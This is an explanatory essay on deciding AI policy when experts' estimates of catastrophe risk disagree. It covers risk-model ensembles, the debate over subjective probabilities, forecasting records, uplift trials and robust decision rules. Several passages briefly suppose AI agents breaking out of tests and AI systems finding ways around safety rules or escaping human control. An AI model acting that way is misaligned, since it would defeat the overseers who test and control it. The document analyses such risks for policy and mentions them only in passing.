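Suppose one risk model gave a 10% chance that AI agents would break out of a test within a year, and another gave 40%. If an analyst trusted them equally at first, she would weight them 20% and 80% after such a break-out. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and a model that predicts small incidents well might not predict large ones well. It is also unclear how she should weight a model that leaves out break-outs. If she treats the omission as a probability of zero, the model loses all its weight after a break-out, although it may still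 be the best guide to phishing.

Without a record, she could weight every model equally, but one very high estimate could then dominate the average, as in the earthquake studies. Reporting every model's figure and explaining why the figures differ would be more informative.

Jackson and colleagues think that agreement on the ranking of safeguards may matter more for decisions than an accurate estimate of total risk. The invented example below shows how agreement on the ranking helps and where it can fail. Models 1 and 2 include only human attackers. Model 3 has the same attackers as Model 2, plus AI agents that break out of tests.

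| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $400 million | $700 million |
| Reduction from checking customers' identities | $10 million | $240 million | $240 million |
| Reduction from blocking harmful requests | $6 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Reduction from isolating tests properly | $0 | $0 | $250 million |

The first two models' totals differ by a factor of 20, but both rank identity checks first, blocking second and isolation last. Model 3 ranks isolation first. The first two agree on isolation's place because they share an omission, though someone who had only those two might reasonably conclude that the ranking is robust. Adding ten more models of human attackers would make the agreement look stronger without correcting the omission.

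An ensemble therefore helps most when its models include different scenarios, not only different numbers. This is hard to arrange when a small group of researchers builds most of the models and relies on the same catalogues, benchmarks and experts. Separate teams could draw up their scenarios before seeing one another's work, and at least one could start from a control structure instead of a list of attacks. Ord and colleagues also suggest splitting an assessment between a blue team, which tries to estimate the risk objectively, and a red team, which argues against it. A red team could begin with the assumptions that all the models share, such as that every attack starts with a person.

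## Should decisions rest on probabilities that experts dispute?

A government that has heard Ann put the probability of a catastrophe at 10% and Ben put it at 0.1% still has to decide what to do. It could average the two estimates, look for a policy that suits both Ann and Ben, or ignore the estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) recommend ignoring them. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise, but argue that a state needs reasons it can explain to the people it restricts. If it limited the open release of AI models, for example, the companies and users who lost out could reasonably reject a guess about the distant future as a justification.

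### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic. One is to point to past cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Deciding which drivers count as similar takes judgement, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

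The forecaster can also reason from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Forecasters of AI risk have no comparable physics to work from. Some estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, this method does not estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

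Both objections apply less to misuse than to the step in Carlsmith's chain where humanity permanently loses power, because analysts of misuse can start from past attacks.

A forecaster who has no past cases or theory on which to base a probability has to ask others to trust her judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind the estimates of bad outcomes.

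Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it, and under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster with a wide range of probabilities in mind therefore does best to report their mean, which a few high values can pull well above the median. Reporting the mean is not really a bias, because a decision requires the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

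### In defence of subjective probabilities

The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) defends stating such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Two engineers might both call a Mars landing by 2050 "unlikely" when one means 5% and the other 25%, and a space agency would plan differently for each. Stating a number also doesn't imply that someone knows much. A person should give heads a 50% chance whether she knows a coin is fair or suspects it is biased but doesn't know which way. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and anyone can ask how much evidence supports it. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about elections, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

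Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that giving a probability to a unique event is fine in principle. They object to what governments might do with a poorly supported one. The two coins show why the support matters. Someone who has to bet immediately should treat both coins alike, but if she can wait, it is worth paying to see a few tosses of the suspect coin and not of the fair one. A weakly supported probability is therefore a reason to look for evidence before making an expensive choice, if waiting is safe.

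### How far a forecasting record extends

Alexander also points to forecasters' track records. Events that the best forecasters give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader who relied on their numbers would do better than one who guessed. Much of the evidence comes from a four-year experiment that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, began in 2011. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), volunteers recruited by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers easily won, even against intelligence analysts. The top 2% of these volunteers became known as superforecasters.

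The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts scored 0.146, about 25% lower than ordinary forecasters' 0.195. It also warns that tournament questions are much tidier than real decisions.

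This record may not extend to distant, vaguely defined events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under researchers' direction, cites a study of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive. In that study, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed.

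Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who slightly exaggerates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so she exaggerates every smaller risk. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

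This makes the task look harder than it is, because most of the noise comes from luck on questions where both forecasters are equally good. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%, and about a thousand such questions would usually be enough to tell them apart by the logarithmic score. Another method is to count how many of the events happen. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens, her estimates are probably too high.

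Forecasters could find out whether they exaggerate small risks of familiar kinds, such as coups or factory explosions, by checking their forecasts on hundreds of questions whose outcomes are known. But no one can assemble that many such questions resembling extinction from AI, and skill at forecasting coups may not carry over to AI.

Some analysts use the long-range forecasts anyway. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the 2022 tournament as the "gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but stresses that its forecasts may be wrong and that the experts and superforecasters disagreed substantially. Using the forecasts is reasonable if the alternative is an unstated guess, but even the best available estimate may be too weak to support a costly policy.

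Narayanan and Kapoor see more use in forecasting milestones, such as AI's effects on employment, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Even then, a question precise enough to score may not measure what matters. When they wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question was about passing exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

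### Checking a risk model before the catastrophe

An actuary can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes this way, and that waiting for a catastrophe to test it would defeat its purpose. They want the models to help people make reasonable decisions, not to predict the future perfectly, but the field has no agreed standard for when a model is good enough.

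Parts of a risk model can be tested, for instance with uplift trials, in which researchers randomly assign novice hackers to work with or without an AI system and compare how many in each group complete a task. Suppose 30 of 100 novices succeed with AI and 15 of 100 without it. The AI system seems to double the success rate, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from a factor of about 1.15 to about 3.5. An analyst whose risk model assumed a factor of five would have to revise it, but analysts who had assumed 1.5 and 3 could both keep their figures.

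Such trials are valuable because people misjudge how much AI helps them. The RAND report describes one by METR in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Newer tools may help more, but an expert who has only watched people use AI could make the same mistake when filling in a risk model.

A trial of this kind doesn't show how many criminals will attempt an attack, and volunteers working for a few hours differ from a gang working for several months. Nobody can run a trial of the final steps towards a catastrophe. If a risk model multiplies four parameters and trials establish three exactly, but the fourth could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the result is still uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Comparing the model with past incidents would test more steps at once, but Jackson and colleagues report that sources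 differ widely on how much damage each incident did.

How accurate a risk model has to be depends on its use. Ranking safeguards takes less accuracy than enforcing a risk threshold. Jackson and colleagues think analysts may need cautious assumptions and upper limits when they use a model to enforce a threshold.

### Two safeguards and a disputed probability

Suppose the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage and the government can adopt one of two safeguards. Independent testing of new AI systems would cost $100 million and prevent a tenth of such catastrophes. A temporary halt to the training of more capable systems would cost $200 billion in lost benefits and prevent half of them. The table shows the cost of each option plus the expected remaining damage, in billions of dollars.

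| Probability of catastrophe without a safeguard | No safeguard | Testing | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Ann) | 1,000 | 900.1 | 700 |
| 5.05% (ordinary average) | 505 | 454.6 | 452.5 |
| 1% (geometric mean) | 100 | 90.1 | 250 |
| 0.1% (Ben) | 10 | 9.1 | 205 |

Someone who minimises expected cost would choose the halt with Ann's probability and testing with Ben's. The switch comes at the break-even probability:

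break-even probability = extra cost / (extra share of catastrophes prevented × damage)

The halt costs $199.9 billion more than testing and prevents another 40% of catastrophes, so the break-even probability is 199.9 / (0.4 × 10,000), or about 5%. Two people with estimates of 3% and 0.03% would both choose testing, though their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, while two people at 6% and 4% would choose differently. Ann and Ben agree that testing is better than doing nothing, because it is better at any probability above 0.01%.

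They could agree on the rest if the cost of the halt changed. At $700 billion, the break-even would rise to 17.5% and both would choose testing. At $2 billion, the break-even would fall to about 0.05% and both would choose the halt.

Ben's break-even would also fall to 0.05% if he counted the catastrophe as a hundred times worse, perhaps because it would prevent future generations from existing. He would then join Ann in supporting the halt. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of reasoning because, if extinction is almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability can justify nearly any measure. Pascal argued in a similar way that the slightest chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. Ann and Ben would then agree almost entirely because of how they value the outcome, rather than because of the evidence.

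Ann and Ben also have to estimate the risk without the safeguards. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that it is unclear how forecasts of AI catastrophe account for people's efforts to prevent it. If Ben says 0.1% because he expects governments to require testing, his figure can't show that testing is unnecessary. The RAND report notes that an official can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change it. It would be better to ask Ann and Ben for a separate probability under each option.

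### Averages, ranges and robust choices

An official who gives Ann and Ben equal weight gets an average of 5.05%, which favours the halt by $2.1 billion. If she gives Ann 49% of the weight, the average favours testing. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 1%, which also favours testing, and by a wide margin. The ordinary average is right if she thinks Ann and Ben are equally likely to be correct. But she has no record on which to base the weights, and a $200 billion decision would depend on them.

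She could keep the whole range from 0.1% to 10% and reject any option that does worse than another at every probability in it. This rules out doing nothing but leaves both safeguards. It also gives her researchers the narrower question of whether the probability is above or below 5%.

Climate economists speak of "deep uncertainty" when nobody can assign a particular probability distribution to the competing models or scenarios. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes two rules for such cases. One is the max-min rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Here that option is the halt, which costs at most $700 billion, compared with up to $900.1 billion for testing. According to the paper, this rule is often too conservative.

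The other rule uses regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. Testing has a regret of $200.1 billion if Ann is right, and the halt has a regret of $195.9 billion if Ben is right. The rule selects the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is narrowly the halt. With two serious options and two possible probabilities, it always gives the same answer as equal weighting, so the official has not avoided the problem of how to weight the experts.

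Researchers usually compare many more possibilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) finds the best policy under each of 100 model structures, then looks for the policy whose largest regret across all 100 structures is smallest.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes robust decision making as stress-testing options in many possible futures and against several measures of success. A small version could create six futures by combining three probabilities of catastrophe (0.1%, 1% and 10%) with two assumptions about the share of catastrophes the halt prevents (half or a quarter). An option could count as acceptable in a given future if it costs at most $100 billion more than the best option there. By that standard, testing is acceptable in five of the six futures and the halt in two. Testing is unacceptable only where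 the probability is 10% and the halt prevents half of catastrophes.

The official now knows which future to worry about, but she shouldn't treat the number of futures favouring each option as a vote, because it depends on which futures somebody chose to list. Adding several with a 20% risk, for example, would shift the count towards the halt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes such techniques as largely untested for advanced AI. It also raises doubts about cost-benefit analysis, which handles unquantifiable harms poorly.

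The one failure suggests a staged plan, in which the government starts testing, spends $5 billion preparing for a halt, and begins the halt only if a specified warning appears. If Ben is right and no halt is needed, the total is about $14 billion. If Ann is right and the warning comes early enough for the halt to work fully, the total is $705 billion. If she is right and no warning comes, it is $905 billion. So the plan's appeal depends on whether there will be warning shots, which Soares and Carlsmith disputed.

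The answer also depends on whether the government acts. The RAND report recommends explicit triggers for reconsidering a policy but advises against letting them change the policy automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams and mastered tests meant to remain difficult for years, but no single milestone of this kind has changed policy dramatically.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

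Under precautionary rules, a government acts against a serious danger before it has proof. In a strict version, developers may not proceed until they have shown that their system is safe. This favours the halt, because Ben cannot prove that the risk is only 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor instead put the burden of proof on the side that wants the halt, and Ann cannot prove that the risk is 10%. The choice of rule determines who loses if the dispute remains unresolved, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

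A strict precautionary rule also fails if both options are dangerous. For instance, a halt might let less careful developers catch up, and the rule would then forbid the halt as well. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One commenter asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk.

The RAND report adds that the harm from premature regulation is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions never pursued, and that people can use the possibility of a catastrophe to defend almost any precautionary spending. It favors starting with measures that are useful whether advanced AI arrives soon or late, such as building technical expertise in government and the capacity to evaluate AI systems.

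Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The same commenter asked whether policies shouldn't also do well if the risk is high. Testing could meet the first standard if it caught at least $100 million worth of ordinary faults. It does poorly on the second because it prevents only a tenth of the expected damage.

### Fixed limits alongside probabilities

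Nuclear regulators combine fixed requirements with probabilities, and Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to do the same, with fixed limits for the gravest dangers. Aircraft manufacturers already work this way. They must show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that is. The US Navy's submarine safety programme relies even more on fixed requirements. It certifies a submarine on verifiable evidence, such as a test of the hull's strength, and does not accept probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them. But engineers have used probabilities to study new submarine technology, such as lithium-ion batteries, for which such evidence does not yet exist.

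A comparable limit for AI might forbid developers from running hacking tests on any network with an outside connection. Ann and Ben could both support this limit without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe, because it is cheap and an inspector can check compliance. The government would then need their disputed estimates only for expensive choices such as the halt.

Fixed limits still involve some judgement about likelihood. A rule that a plane must survive the loss of one engine, but not of all its engines at once, presumably reflects a view of which failures are likely enough to plan for. Aircraft regulators can base that view on long experience, but AI regulators have little to draw on.

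Touzet and colleagues also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero. They accept that AI developers cannot yet guarantee this, partly because AI systems can find ways around safety rules and nobody can directly test for a catastrophic loss of control. They therefore call for urgent research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe. If a government enforced a zero limit before that research succeeded, it would have to forbid any system that might cause such a harm. Ann and Ben would then be arguing about a halt again.
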